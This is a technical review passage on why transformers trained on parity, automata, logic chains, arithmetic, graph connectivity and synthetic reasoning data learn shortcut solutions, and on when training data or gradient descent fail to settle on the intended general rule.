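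"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves in its first theorem that every semiautomaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length, T. The shortcut combines the symbols' effects before knowing the state. Suppose a light has three buttons, ON, OFF and TOGGLE, and someone presses ON, TOGGLE, TOGGLE, TOGGLE. The first two presses together turn the light off and the last two together leave it unchanged, so the full sequence turns it off whether it started on or off.

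1. Combine neighbouring pairs. ON followed by TOGGLE leaves the light off, whatever its state was before. TOGGLE followed by TOGGLE changes nothing.
2. Combine the two results. "Leave it off" followed by "change nothing" leaves it off.

Four button presses took two rounds instead of four steps because each round halves the number of pieces. At that rate, 100 presses take seven rounds and a million take 20. The network has to represent an effect on every possible state, not just the current one, so its width grows with the number of states.

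The second theorem shows that many semiautomata have shortcuts whose depth does not grow with T. For the light, a network can find the most recent ON or OFF, count the TOGGLEs since then, and check whether the count is odd, using the same few layers for any number of presses. The general result relies on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows that any semiautomaton can be broken down into simple units, much as an integer can be factored into primes. If the only units are memory cells and counters that wrap around, the semiautomaton is *solvable*, and a transformer can simulate it at constant depth.

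A constant-depth shortcut can still require a large network. The depth bound grows slightly faster than the square of the number of states, and the width bound grows far faster. Part of the width also increases with T, because the counters need a table that maps each total to its remainder. This is the table that fails on unfamiliar counts in parity, so even a solvable semiautomaton with an exact constant-depth shortcut can have this weakness when a network learns it from examples.

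The smallest non-solvable semiautomaton has 60 states and tracks the order of five objects under even permutations, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer of constant depth, polynomial width and ordinary numerical precision can simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton at large T unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal. TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using gates that take a majority vote. NC¹ contains those that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve using ordinary two-input gates. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the classes differ. If they do, logarithmic depth is the best possible for non-solvable semiautomata.

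### What trained networks learned

These theorems establish that shortcuts exist but do not guarantee that training finds them. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using sequences of 100 symbols. Each network saw at most a few million sequences, out of more than 10³⁰ possible ones for most tasks, so it could not have memorised them. For every task, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy at some depth. The median run was often much worse, as these examples show:

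| Task | States | Layers | Best of 20 runs (%) | Median run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving along a row of nine cells | 9 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 2 | 2 | 99.8 | 83.0 |
| Addition modulo 4 | 4 | 4 | 99.9 | 64.2 |
| Even permutations of four objects | 12 | 10 | 99.1 | 74.1 |
| Even permutations of five objects | 60 | 7 | 100 | 77.2 |
| All permutations of five objects | 120 | 8 | 51.8 | 37.6 |
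| All permutations of five objects | 120 | 16 | 99.9 | 99.1 |

The scores measure accuracy at each position, so 99% still allows an average of one error per sequence. They show that gradient descent can find shallow solutions, but not that it does so reliably.

The number of layers is also weak evidence about which solution a network found. The even permutations of four objects form a solvable semiautomaton and those of five do not, so in theory five objects should require more depth. In the experiments, networks needed ten layers to pass 99% accuracy with four objects but only seven layers with five. Liu and colleagues think the five-object task may have been easier to learn because its labels carry more information.

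The clearest match between theory and training came from the row of cells. The inputs move a marker left or right, and it stays put if a move would take it past an end. A third theorem gives a two-layer shortcut for this. The first layer adds up the moves, and the second finds the last time the marker was at an end, because only the moves since then count. In a trained four-layer network, first-layer attention was spread evenly over the sequence, as a sum requires, and some heads in the last layer attended to the most recent visit to an end.

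Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, later found stronger evidence for the logarithmic method. They trained language models to track permutations of three or five objects over 100 steps, mostly starting from a pretrained model with 160 million weights. They used *activation patching*, which replaces an internal activation with the one from another input to see how this changes the output. If a model combines neighbouring groups as in the light example, information from early symbols should move towards the end of the sequence in growing jumps. Replacing the activations at those early positions should then stop affecting the answer, and the number of positions that no longer matter should roughly double with each layer. They found this pattern in all the models they describe, and no sign of step-by-step tracking.

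Some models also used parity as a first step. A permutation is odd or even depending on how many swaps produce it, and the parity of a sequence depends only on how many odd permutations it contains. These models computed the sequence's parity in their early layers, which ruled out half of the possible orders. They then found the exact order by combining groups. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could learn different methods. Models without the parity step generally did better on longer sequences. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports a similar split for sorting.

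Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then became much less accurate. A lack of depth probably didn't cause the drop, since one extra round of combining doubles the length the method can handle, and the models had more layers than they needed. The method is exact in theory, so the learned version must differ from it somewhere. Li and colleagues caution that their tests find signs that each method must produce, but these signs aren't enough to fully identify the method.

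In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found another sign of limited generality without testing on longer sequences. They compared how much training data networks needed for parity, addition modulo larger numbers, and permutations. Learning one length helped recurrent networks learn another. It gave transformers little or no help, and sometimes made the other length harder, which suggests that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. A transformer that counted the 1s could use the same table of counts at every length, but one that worked directly from the average could not, because an average of 0.5 means two 1s in a string of four and three in a string of six. Working from the average would explain the lack of sharing, though the experiment does not establish that the networks did this.

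Researchers still cannot predict which shortcut a network will learn. One open question listed in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) is when training favours the constant-depth methods over combining inputs in groups or processing them step by step.

### Skipping to the end of a chain

Parity also provides a shortcut through chains of negations. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, gave transformers lists of assignments in random order, such as:

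a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = +b

The network has to output the value of every variable, either +1 or −1. If +1 stands for true and −1 for false, a minus sign is the NOT operation and a plus sign copies the value. Following the chain gives a = +1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = +1.

A faster way to find d is to count the minus signs. Because d is the only variable that appears just once, it must be the last in the chain. Its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even. Here there are two, so d is +1. The network doesn't need to compute b or c, or even work out the order of the chain.

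Zhang and colleagues trained two 12-layer transformers, BERT and ALBERT, on chains of 12 variables numbered 0 to 11. Both learned variable 11 before almost all the others, although a network that followed the chain would be expected to learn variable 0 first and variable 11 last. Their accuracy on variable 11 later fell, then rose again together with their accuracy on the rest. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the shortcut first, then replaced it with a solution that worked for all 12 variables. They write that the networks "perhaps" count minus signs. The caution is appropriate because their evidence is the order of learning, not an inspection of the circuit.

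The shortcut can also help determine other variables. If a network has the value d = +1 and the equation d = −c, it can work backwards to c = −1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some networks use this to fill in the chain from both ends.

Counting minus signs fails when the list is not a single chain. In a = +1; b = −a; c = −a, both b and c are −1, but counting two minus signs gives +1. Repeated assignments cause the same problem because they add minus signs without changing any values. The training data contained only single chains without repeats, so the shortcut made no errors on it.

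To see whether the shortcut harmed generalisation, the researchers trained one set of networks to give the values of variables 0 to 4 and another to give those plus variable 11. Both sets received the complete list of assignments and were tested on all 12 variables. Despite the extra label, the second set did worse just beyond variable 4, on variable 5 for BERT and variable 6 for ALBERT. Training on variable 11 had reinforced a calculation that didn't help with variables in the middle of the chain.

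This is good evidence that adding correct labels can make a network less general. The size of the effect is less certain, because accuracy varied a lot between runs and the repeated runs that Zhang and colleagues show come from a different experiment. The shortcut was avoidable. Networks did not learn variable 11 early if they had first been trained on ordinary text, or if the researchers had prepared their attention to link identical symbols and to link neighbouring ones.

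In the same work, Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that a network can skip steps and still generalise. They used chains of 20 variables and supervised the first 14, and the 12-layer networks did well on the remaining six. A network that resolved one variable per layer could resolve only 12. They conclude that these networks may have learned a more compact method that still works on longer chains.

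### Adding numbers without following the variables

Counting minus signs works because the order of negations doesn't affect the result. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found a related shortcut in arithmetic, where order sometimes matters. They trained a 12-layer transformer on short chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23. When the steps always came in the order of calculation, the network solved all new problems of up to five steps, 99% of those with six, and nearly 90% of those with seven. Activation patching indicated that it computed each intermediate result in turn.

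Given a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, a network can find c by adding the numbers with their signs, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, without working out a or b. The shortcut fails if the middle step is b = 3 − a. The signs in front of the numbers then give 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, but the correct answer is −1, or 22 modulo 23, because subtracting a reverses the signs of the 6 and the 2.

On shuffled five-step problems, the network was right 90% of the time when no step subtracted a variable, 9% when one did and 3% when two did. Its accuracy was similarly low when the researchers put the steps of the test problems back in order. Lin and colleagues conclude that it was adding signed numbers instead of following the variables.

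Unlike in parity and LEGO, the shortcut here also gave many wrong answers during training, because a quarter of the later steps in the training data subtracted a variable. The network solved only about 40% of five-step problems on an ordinary test. The shortcut is therefore a partial solution that training failed to improve, rather than a full shortcut circuit. More examples of subtracted variables might not have fixed the problem, since the network already had plenty. Lin and colleagues report that it persisted with more data and with other models.

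Shuffled assignments do not always lead to this outcome. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025), a 12-layer transformer learned to find a variable's value in a 17-line program. Each line sets a variable to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the answer can be up to four assignments away. The programs also contain other chains, some of which branch off from the relevant one, so a total over the whole input does not help find the answer.

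The network first learned to pick a digit from the first or second line, which gave 56% accuracy because long chains tended to start there. It later reached over 99.9%. Activation patching showed the correct digit passing from one assignment to the next along the relevant chain until it reached the position where the network answers. But in many programs with the answer on the first line, the network still used the old shortcut and sent the digit directly to the output. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general method of following the chain was built on top of the shortcut and overrode it only when necessary.

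This network did move from a shortcut to following a chain, but the task involves copying values and no logical operators. Its high accuracy is for new programs with the same number of lines and the same range of chain lengths as in training. The network was also much larger than most in this field, with 37.8 million weights.

### MAJORITY, an unexpected circuit that generalises

A network can learn a general rule without using the method its designers had in mind. One example is MAJORITY, which returns 1 when more than half of the bits are 1. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved in 2022 that a one-layer transformer can compute it by attending equally to every bit and checking whether the average exceeds 0.5. In *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY*, Elimadi (2026) trained such a transformer to see whether it would learn this solution.

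The network was so small that two numbers completely described its attention: the score between bits with the same value and the score between bits with different values. In all ten runs, these were about +0.55 and −0.55, respectively. Attention weights depend on the exponential of the score, so each bit gave about three times as much weight to a bit with the same value as to one with a different value.

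In a string with seven 1s and four 0s, each 1 puts 84% of its attention on the 1s, and each 0 puts 37% on them. The network averages these figures over all 11 positions and gets 67%, whereas equal attention would give 64%. The learned method therefore exaggerates the share of whichever value is more common. Because it treats 0s and 1s symmetrically, an even split gives exactly 50% at any length. Elimadi trained the networks on strings of 11 bits, and all ten runs were 100% accurate on strings of 301 bits.

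The MAJORITY circuit is a computational shortcut because it uses far fewer steps than counting bit by bit. Nothing suggests that it is also a statistical shortcut. Unlike parity, which requires the exact count, MAJORITY only requires determining whether the average of the bits is above or below one half, whatever the string's length.

Training on strings of even length gave much worse results. Elimadi attributes this to ties, which make up about 22% of random 12-bit strings and which the training data labelled 0, arguing that MAJORITY is undefined for a tie and that ties keep the network from learning its usual attention pattern. Average accuracy on 100-bit strings rose from 70.9% with ties to 95.8% without them, about the same as after training on odd lengths.

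The comparison convincingly shows that ties were responsible, but the numbers also fit a simpler explanation. Labelling ties 0 is consistent with the rule "more than half". To follow that rule on 12-bit strings, a network must separate six 1s from seven, so its threshold can be anywhere between 50% and 58%. A threshold at the midpoint, about 54%, makes no mistakes at length 12. At length 100, it misclassifies every string with 51 to 54 ones, which is about 28% of random strings. Its accuracy would therefore be about 72%, close to the 70.9% that Elimadi measured. Without ties, the network only has to separate five 1s from seven, and the midpoint is exactly 50%.

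## When does the training data fail to pin down the operator?

Training data fail to pin down an operator whenever some other function gives the same answers on every training example. Such functions nearly always exist. A truth table for four variables has 16 rows. If 12 of them appear in training, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to fill in the other four, and all 16 functions fit the data. With ten variables and half of the 1,024 rows, 2⁵¹² functions fit, more than 10¹⁵⁴. Only one of these functions is the intended operator, and they all have the same training loss.

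A trained network still computes one particular function, so something other than its loss on the examples must determine which one. The data can narrow the choice only if the learner assumes something about how seen and unseen cases are related. The most precisely studied assumption is that pieces of an input are interchangeable if they have behaved alike so far.

### Interchangeable fragments

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, use this assumption to define pattern matching. They consider functions with two steps,

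t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃),

where the learner sees the three inputs and the output t, but never the intermediate value f₁(x₁, x₂).

Suppose the first step is a OR b, and the third input names a language in which the second step gives the answer. Of the twelve possible inputs, seven are in the training data (plain entries in this table) and five are not (italics).

| a, b | English | French | German |
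|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | non | nein |
| 0, 1 | yes | oui | *ja (not covered)* |
| 1, 0 | yes | *oui (covered)* | *ja (not covered)* |
| 1, 1 | *yes (not covered)* | *oui (not covered)* | ja |

In the training data, the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give "yes" with English, which is evidence that they are interchangeable. Since (0, 1) with French gives "oui", a learner can correctly infer that (1, 0) with French does too, even though it has never seen that input.

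The same reasoning fails for (1, 1), which appears only with German. The only other pair that appears with German is (0, 0), which has a different answer. Nothing in the data links (1, 1) to (0, 1) or (1, 0), so substitution cannot determine the four remaining entries.

Chang and colleagues call two fragments *functionally k-equivalent* if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same output in every shared context. They then draw a graph of all possible inputs, with a line between any two that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. The *k-coverage* of a training set is the set of all inputs connected to a training example by a chain of these lines. A learner that relies only on substitution has no basis for its answers outside this set. Coverage depends on the data, not the network, so a researcher can compute it before training and predict which test inputs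 will be hard.

An ordinary check that each part appears in the training data would not flag the four uncovered entries. The data includes 1 OR 1 and the English word for "true", but no evidence connecting the two.

However, a person who knew that the first step returns a truth value could fill in all four entries. The German answers for (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ, so their truth values must differ. Since there are only two truth values, (1, 1) must have the same one as (0, 1). Coverage therefore limits what a learner can infer by substitution, but a learner with a stronger assumption can infer more. The transformer that recovered a hidden entry of XOR had another source of information, because that entry affected later rows.

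### How much evidence networks need

To test these predictions, Chang and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on two-step functions over 50 tokens. Both steps were random lookup tables, which removed regularities such as a OR b equalling b OR a. The training examples used only 70% of the entries in each table. On test inputs that needed one of the other entries, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training lasted. This was a control, since no learner could work out a random entry it had never seen.

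The more informative test recombined entries used in training. With 5,000 training examples, every such test input was already within coverage at k = 1, but one shared context was not enough in practice. In networks trained on 10,000 examples, accuracy rose earlier for inputs with several shared contexts than for inputs with few.

Agreement in a single shared context doesn't show that two fragments are equivalent, because fragments with different intermediate values can give the same output by chance. With random tables over 50 tokens, such fragments agree in about one context in 50. If the output were a random truth value, they would agree in one context in two, so a learner would need to see agreement in more contexts before it could safely treat two fragments as the same.

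Chang and colleagues also proved that, for n tokens, the number of examples substitution needs to cover every new combination grows roughly as n to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k. The exponent measured for the transformers was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens required almost five times as much data. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights left the exponent between 2.13 and 2.28, so a larger network did not make up for missing data.

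Functions that repeat a variable, as logical formulas often do, remained difficult even with plenty of data. In (a OR b) XOR b, for example, b affects the result twice. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both make the OR true, but they are no longer interchangeable because the final answers are 0 and 1 respectively. When Chang and colleagues trained networks on random functions with this structure, the networks did not fully generalise even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available inputs in training. One network reached 96% after an extremely long run, but its activations had a separate version of the intermediate value for each value of the repeated token and no common representation, so it had learned many small operators instead of a general one.

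Chang and colleagues also apply their account to negation, arguing that a learner that only matches patterns cannot conclude from a finite number of examples that NOT applies to every well-formed statement. This is consistent with the transformers that failed on NOT before OR, but it does not explain why the same kind of transformer scored 98% on NOT before an unfamiliar variable. Replacing a with b in a formula changes the correct answer, so the two variables are not interchangeable in the sense the account requires. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that networks can generalise in other ways, such as by reusing one operation in several places, and the 98% score may be an example of this. The comparison between their account and these results is loose, because their definitions cover only inputs of a fixed length.

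### Different sequences with the same effect

Pruthi and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole sequences of functions. Their networks trained only on final outputs could handle an unseen sequence mainly when training contained another sequence with the same overall effect. Two sequences F and F′ are *composition equivalent* on a set of inputs if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in that set. The degree of sharing between training and test is the fraction of test sequences that have an equivalent in training.

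The researchers varied this fraction without changing the amount of data. They grouped equivalent sequences and began with a split in which no group appeared in both the training and test sets. To make the sets share more groups, they swapped about half of a test group's members for members of a training group. The resulting rise in accuracy therefore came from which sequences were in the training set, not how many.

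When the researchers added a "do nothing" function that could appear anywhere in a sequence of random lookup tables, the same kind of network improved from 0% to a nearly perfect score on unseen sequences. Moving the "do nothing" step creates a sequence that looks new but computes a function the network has already learned. Someone who used such steps as padding could easily mistake the high score for evidence of composition.

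The second part of the account is *module coverage*, which concerns whether each function appears in the same positions and beside the same neighbours in training and test. For sequences with m positions, the shift in positions is

D_pos = (1/m) Σⱼ D_KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ)),

where Tⱼ is the function in position j. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It is infinite if a function appears at test in a position where training never put it. A similar formula measures the shift in neighbouring pairs.

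Accuracy fell steadily as D_pos increased, even in networks that had also trained on the intermediate outputs. Such networks may still tie a function to the positions where it appeared in training.

The two accounts agree that a network can succeed on an unseen input because it is equivalent to something in training, and that a test of new combinations is hard only where no such equivalence is available. Both attribute failures to the data instead of the size of the network. Chang and colleagues look for interchangeable pieces of input within one fixed function, whereas Pruthi and colleagues compare the functions that different sequences produce. Pruthi and colleagues also found their effect in a larger network. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to predict what programs output, accuracy rose substantially if the training set included other programs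 with the same function, with the number of training examples again held constant.

### Graphs that favour a heuristic

In the cases so far, the data left the choice of function open. Data can also favour the wrong function if the network is too shallow to compute the right one on every training example. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with graphs, sets of nodes with edges between some of them. For each pair of nodes, the network must predict whether a path connects them.

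A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes was almost perfect on new random graphs. But it got almost none completely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten nodes with an edge between every pair in the same group.

Theory and experiments with a simplified transformer point to two competing solutions, a heuristic and an algorithm. The heuristic predicts that a path connects two nodes if both have many edges. This often works on random graphs, but it fails on the two separate groups, where every node has nine edges and more than half of all pairs have no path between them. The algorithm extends paths step by step. It starts from a matrix A that has a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and for each node paired with itself. An entry of the matrix power Aᵈ is positive exactly when a path of at most d edges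 connects the two corresponding nodes.

The number of layers limits how far this algorithm can reach. Each layer of the simplified transformer multiplies together three copies of the information it has, so the reach triples from 1 edge to 3, then 9, then 27. Ye and colleagues proved that a network with L layers can solve every graph whose *diameter*, the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes, is at most 3^L. They also proved that no such network with non-negative weights can solve every graph of diameter 3^L + 1.

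This boundary determines which solution a training graph favours:

- **Diameter at most 3^L.** The algorithm can find every connection. Disconnected graphs raise the loss of the heuristic, because it predicts connections that do not exist, so training pushes its weights towards zero.
- **Diameter above 3^L.** Some connected nodes are too far apart for the algorithm. Guessing from the number of edges gets some of those pairs right, so strengthening the heuristic lowers the loss.

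A graph of diameter 12 thus favours the heuristic in a two-layer network, whose limit is 9, but a three-layer network can handle it. The two chains in the test had a diameter of exactly 9, so the original network had enough layers to solve them and failed because of its training data. After the researchers removed all training graphs with a diameter above 9, an ordinary two-layer transformer generalised to the chains. Keeping a small proportion of those graphs did little harm in the simplified model.

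Removing too many graphs also caused failures. One-layer networks have a diameter limit of 3, and those trained only on graphs of diameter up to 2 solved the shorter test chains but not the longer ones. Graphs at the limit were the most useful for training. This may be why adding layers did not fix the original network, since a three-layer network has a limit of 27, which no graph with 20 nodes can reach.

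The proofs assume a simplified architecture, non-negative weights and symmetrical treatment of the nodes. The result for ordinary transformers is experimental, but it confirms the most useful prediction, that removing training data can produce a more general solution.

### Cues that come from random sampling

Two studies from 2022 had already found that the way researchers sample logic problems affects what a network learns. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), each problem lists some facts, some rules such as "if A and B, then C", and a statement, and the network must say whether the statement follows. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer, on 560,000 problems needing up to six steps of reasoning. They also set the weights of a BERT network by hand so that it solved all these problems, which shows that BERT has enough capacity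 to solve them.

The problems were generated in two ways. *Rules first* draws facts and rules at random, then computes which statements follow. *Answers first* assigns each statement a truth value, then draws facts and rules consistent with those values. Either method can produce any problem in the set. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Training problems | Test problems | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
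|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds together gave high accuracy on both. But when the researchers slightly changed the answers-first method so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

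The training data fails to pin down the operator partly because the number of rules in a problem is an unintended cue to the answer. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never makes a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more true statements. Among the rules-first problems, the answer was "true" in about 50% of those with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. A network can therefore lower its loss by counting the rules without applying any of them.

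Zhang and colleagues removed this cue for most of the data by discarding problems until each number of rules had equally many true and false answers. A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step answers-first problems, up from 57.3%. The improvement shows that the cue had lowered accuracy, and the remaining errors suggest that other cues did too.

The number of problems that must be generated grows quickly as more cues are removed at once. If a fraction p > 1/2 of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", balancing the answers means keeping only a fraction 2(1 − p) of those problems. For problems with 15 facts, p was 0.908, which requires generating at least 5.5 times as many problems. For those that also had an average rule length in a particular range, p rose to 0.975 and the factor to 20. For those that also had a particular number of rules, p rose to 0.991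 and the factor to about 56.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, which is right if reasoning means applying the rules correctly to any problem. However, the network trained on rules-first problems transferred almost perfectly to answers-first problems of up to two steps. It might have followed short chains properly and relied on cues for longer ones, but we cannot confirm this from the accuracies alone.

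In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) found that random sampling can also make most problems too easy. Their networks read sets of sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Some carpenter is not a dentist", and had to decide whether the sentences could all be true together. Longer sets were hardly any harder. Proofs of contradiction used an average of 3.5 sentences in contradictory sets of 15 to 30 sentences, and 3.58 in sets of 30 to 45.

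The researchers therefore fine-tuned some pretrained transformers on ordinary random problems and others on problems whose contradictions had long proofs. For sentences with relative clauses, such as "Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter", the first group recognised 99% of contradictions with short proofs and 70% of those with long ones. The second group recognised 99% of those with long proofs but only 33% of those with short ones, which would not happen if the models had learned the logic.

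Schlegel and colleagues also built problems around chains of sentences of a chosen length. A model trained on chains of two to six sentences was 96% accurate on tests with chains of up to ten. On random problems from the same fragment of English it scored 54%, close to chance, even though the constructed data included every possible type of contradiction. Only one of the three models they tried learned the constructed problems at all. Still, a model that succeeds on longer inputs may fail on inputs from a different source.

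### More examples or more informative ones

One objection is that all these networks just needed more data. In principle, enough data must work for a finite task, because only one function fits a complete truth table. More data also worked in practice for the two-step functions that Chang and colleagues studied. With 50 tokens, accuracy on new combinations jumped to nearly 100% at around 20,000 examples, because random sampling had by then added enough shared contexts.

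That remedy works only if the sampling method can supply the missing evidence. In the table of languages, adding (1, 0) with French would only confirm a link that the data already contain. Adding (1, 1) with English would link (1, 1) to both (0, 1) and (1, 0), which would cover every remaining entry. If the sampling method never produces (1, 1) with English or French, or either of the other two pairs with German, more examples will not create that link. Similarly, a million more formulas without NOT before OR would contain no direct example of what NOT does to an OR.

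In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trained small transformers to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test used such phrases as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Adding 60% more training sentences with the same structures but different words barely changed test accuracy, which was 1.7% with the extra sentences and 2.1% without them.

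Adding a different structure did help. In a version of the task where accuracy began at 0%, adding training sentences that used phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" as both subjects and objects raised it to 32%. When the new phrases appeared only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. Moisio and colleagues argue that a network needs evidence that the two kinds of phrase belong to the same category. Sharing the object position provides that evidence, much as a shared context provides evidence that two fragments are interchangeable. Accuracy varied widely between runs (standard deviation 17.6 percentage points), so the size of the gain is uncertain. In the image experiments in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, more diverse data also helped, with more classes or training combinations but no more pictures.

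Researchers disagree about whether a network should be expected to succeed without such evidence. According to Moisio and colleagues, Geiger and others argued in 2019 that a test is fair only if training shows each function with every kind of argument it will receive. By that standard, NOT before OR is an unfair test. Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict, since people can understand a sentence whose structure they have never met. The disagreement matters less for finding out whether a network has a general operator, since a network that fails the test lacks one even if the test was unfair.

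## Why does gradient descent reach the shortcut first, and does longer training replace it?

Gradient descent tends to reach a shortcut first when the shortcut needs smaller weights than the general rule or gets a stronger signal from the early training steps. Longer training replaces the shortcut only if something still favours the general rule after both fit the training data. In modular addition, for example, the general rule is favoured because computing the sums takes smaller weights than storing thousands of them. But a shortcut that makes no training errors and needs smaller weights than the general rule can stay in place indefinitely.

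### A preference for low degree

The preference is easiest to see if we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1. XOR then becomes multiplication, because x₁x₂ is −1 when exactly one of the two bits is −1. Every function of bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. For example, the majority of three bits is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). The *degree* of a function is the number of bits in its longest product, which is 2 for XOR and 3 for the majority of three bits.

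Now suppose that x₂ is +1 in every training example. Then x₁x₂ and x₁ give the same answers in training. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) found that networks usually learn x₁, which has the lower degree. When x₂ is −1, the correct answer is −x₁, so a network that has learned x₁ is wrong on every such input.

More generally, Abbe and colleagues rank all the functions that fit the training data by how much weight they put on the highest-degree products, then on the next highest, and so on. Exactly one function comes lowest, and training tends towards it. If the training data leave out one row of XOR's truth table, this function is x₁ + x₂ − 1:

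| x₁ | x₂ | XOR (x₁x₂) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (never in training) | +1 | −3 |

A transformer received 15 bits, of which only these two mattered, and learned almost exactly the function in the last column. Unlike the cellular automaton, this task had no later rows to expose the error.

Abbe and colleagues proved the preference only for some very simple networks. In a *random features model*, the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training changes only the output weights. With d input bits, representing a product of k bits requires output weights whose squares sum to at least the order of dᵏ. With 100 input bits, the sum for a product of two bits is therefore about 100 times as large as for a single bit. Gradient descent that starts with output weights of zero finds the solution with the smallest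 sum that fits the data, so it avoids long products wherever shorter ones fit. The proof assumes that the function depends on a fixed number of bits as d grows and that the neurons meet certain conditions. If each neuron squares its input, for example, single bits have no advantage over pairs.

The other proofs cover two kinds of linear network, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs. When one bit never changes during training and the starting weights are small, these networks learn that bit's effect as a constant, so their output does not depend on the bit itself.

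For transformers, the evidence is experimental, and there are exceptions. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer in which each position could attend only to earlier ones, with no separate information about position. The target was the product of two bits out of 16, with one of the two frozen at +1. The preference for low degree held in most of the eight placements they tried, but not when the relevant bits were the first two and the first was frozen. In that case the network learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁, a mixture of the shortcut and XOR. When x₀ is −1, this gives −0.10x₁, which has the right sign but a tenth of the right size. Ordinary feed-forward networks also learned mixtures. A transformer trained on the parity of four bits with one frozen came close to the true function when there were no other inputs, but learned the shortcut when the input included a few irrelevant bits.

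The same preference gives another reason, besides the limits of counting, why networks trained on parity fail on longer strings. If no training string contains more than r ones, some function of degree r or less agrees with parity on all of them, however many bits the strings have. A network that favours low degree will learn that function instead of parity. Abbe and colleagues used this to design a training method that starts with strings containing few ones and gradually allows more, so that each stage needs only slightly longer products than the last. A feed-forward network trained this way learned the parity of 30 bits, but the same network failed without the staged order, even with 100,000 examples.

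### Functions that depend on every bit

Degree is closely related to average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, which limits one-layer transformers on parity. For a function whose outputs are always +1 or −1, the squared coefficients of its products add up to 1, and the average sensitivity is the average degree of those products, weighted by their squared coefficients. Parity of n bits is a single product of all n bits, so its degree and average sensitivity both equal n.

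Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer computing such a function has very little room for error in its weights. They measure this with *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output when every weight moves by a small random amount. For a transformer with outputs of ±1, very long inputs and tiny changes to the weights, they show that

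sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity) / n − (a small error term).

The error term shrinks quickly as the network gets wider. For parity, the bound approaches 1, which is as bad as always answering 0. The bound goes to zero for majority, whose average sensitivity grows like √n, and for a function that returns only the first bit.

Transformers pool information through attention, which takes averages, so one bit out of a thousand barely changes the result. To make that bit decisive, the network must amplify a tiny difference. It can use large weights or layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its own spread and so magnifies differences when the spread is small. Slight changes to the weights upset this amplification, so a network very close to an exact solution for parity will still fail on long enough strings.

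Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity but stayed far lower for majority and two other low-sensitivity functions. During training on 25-bit parity, the loss fell to zero just as sharpness jumped.

They also tested whether the bias affects a network's outputs on unseen inputs. They made random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The functions that the transformers computed over all inputs were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained on all 1,024 inputs of a learned function ended up with lower sharpness than those trained on all inputs of the original. This supports the idea that training settles on less sensitive functions because small changes in the weights affect them less.

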